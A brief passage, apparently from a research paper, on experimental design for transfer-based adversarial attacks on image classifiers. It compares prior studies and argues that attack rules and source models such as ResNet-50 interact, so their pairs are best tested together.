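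Existing studies cover parts of this design. Li and colleagues cross rules with architectures, but adversarially train only one source architecture. Jiang and Chen cross resizing and movement with ordinary and robust sources and keep sources and targets separate, but most of their attacks are variants of momentum with DI. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) crosses four architectures with two kinds of training, but uses only one rule.

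Results for ordinary and robust targets should be kept separate, since averaging them would hide the largest interactions. If $\gamma_{rst}$ were small within each group, researchers could keep developing rules using ResNet-50 as the source, developing sources using I-FGSM as the rule, and then combining the best of each. The results for robust sources suggest that this would often produce a weaker attack than testing pairs of rules and sources directly.
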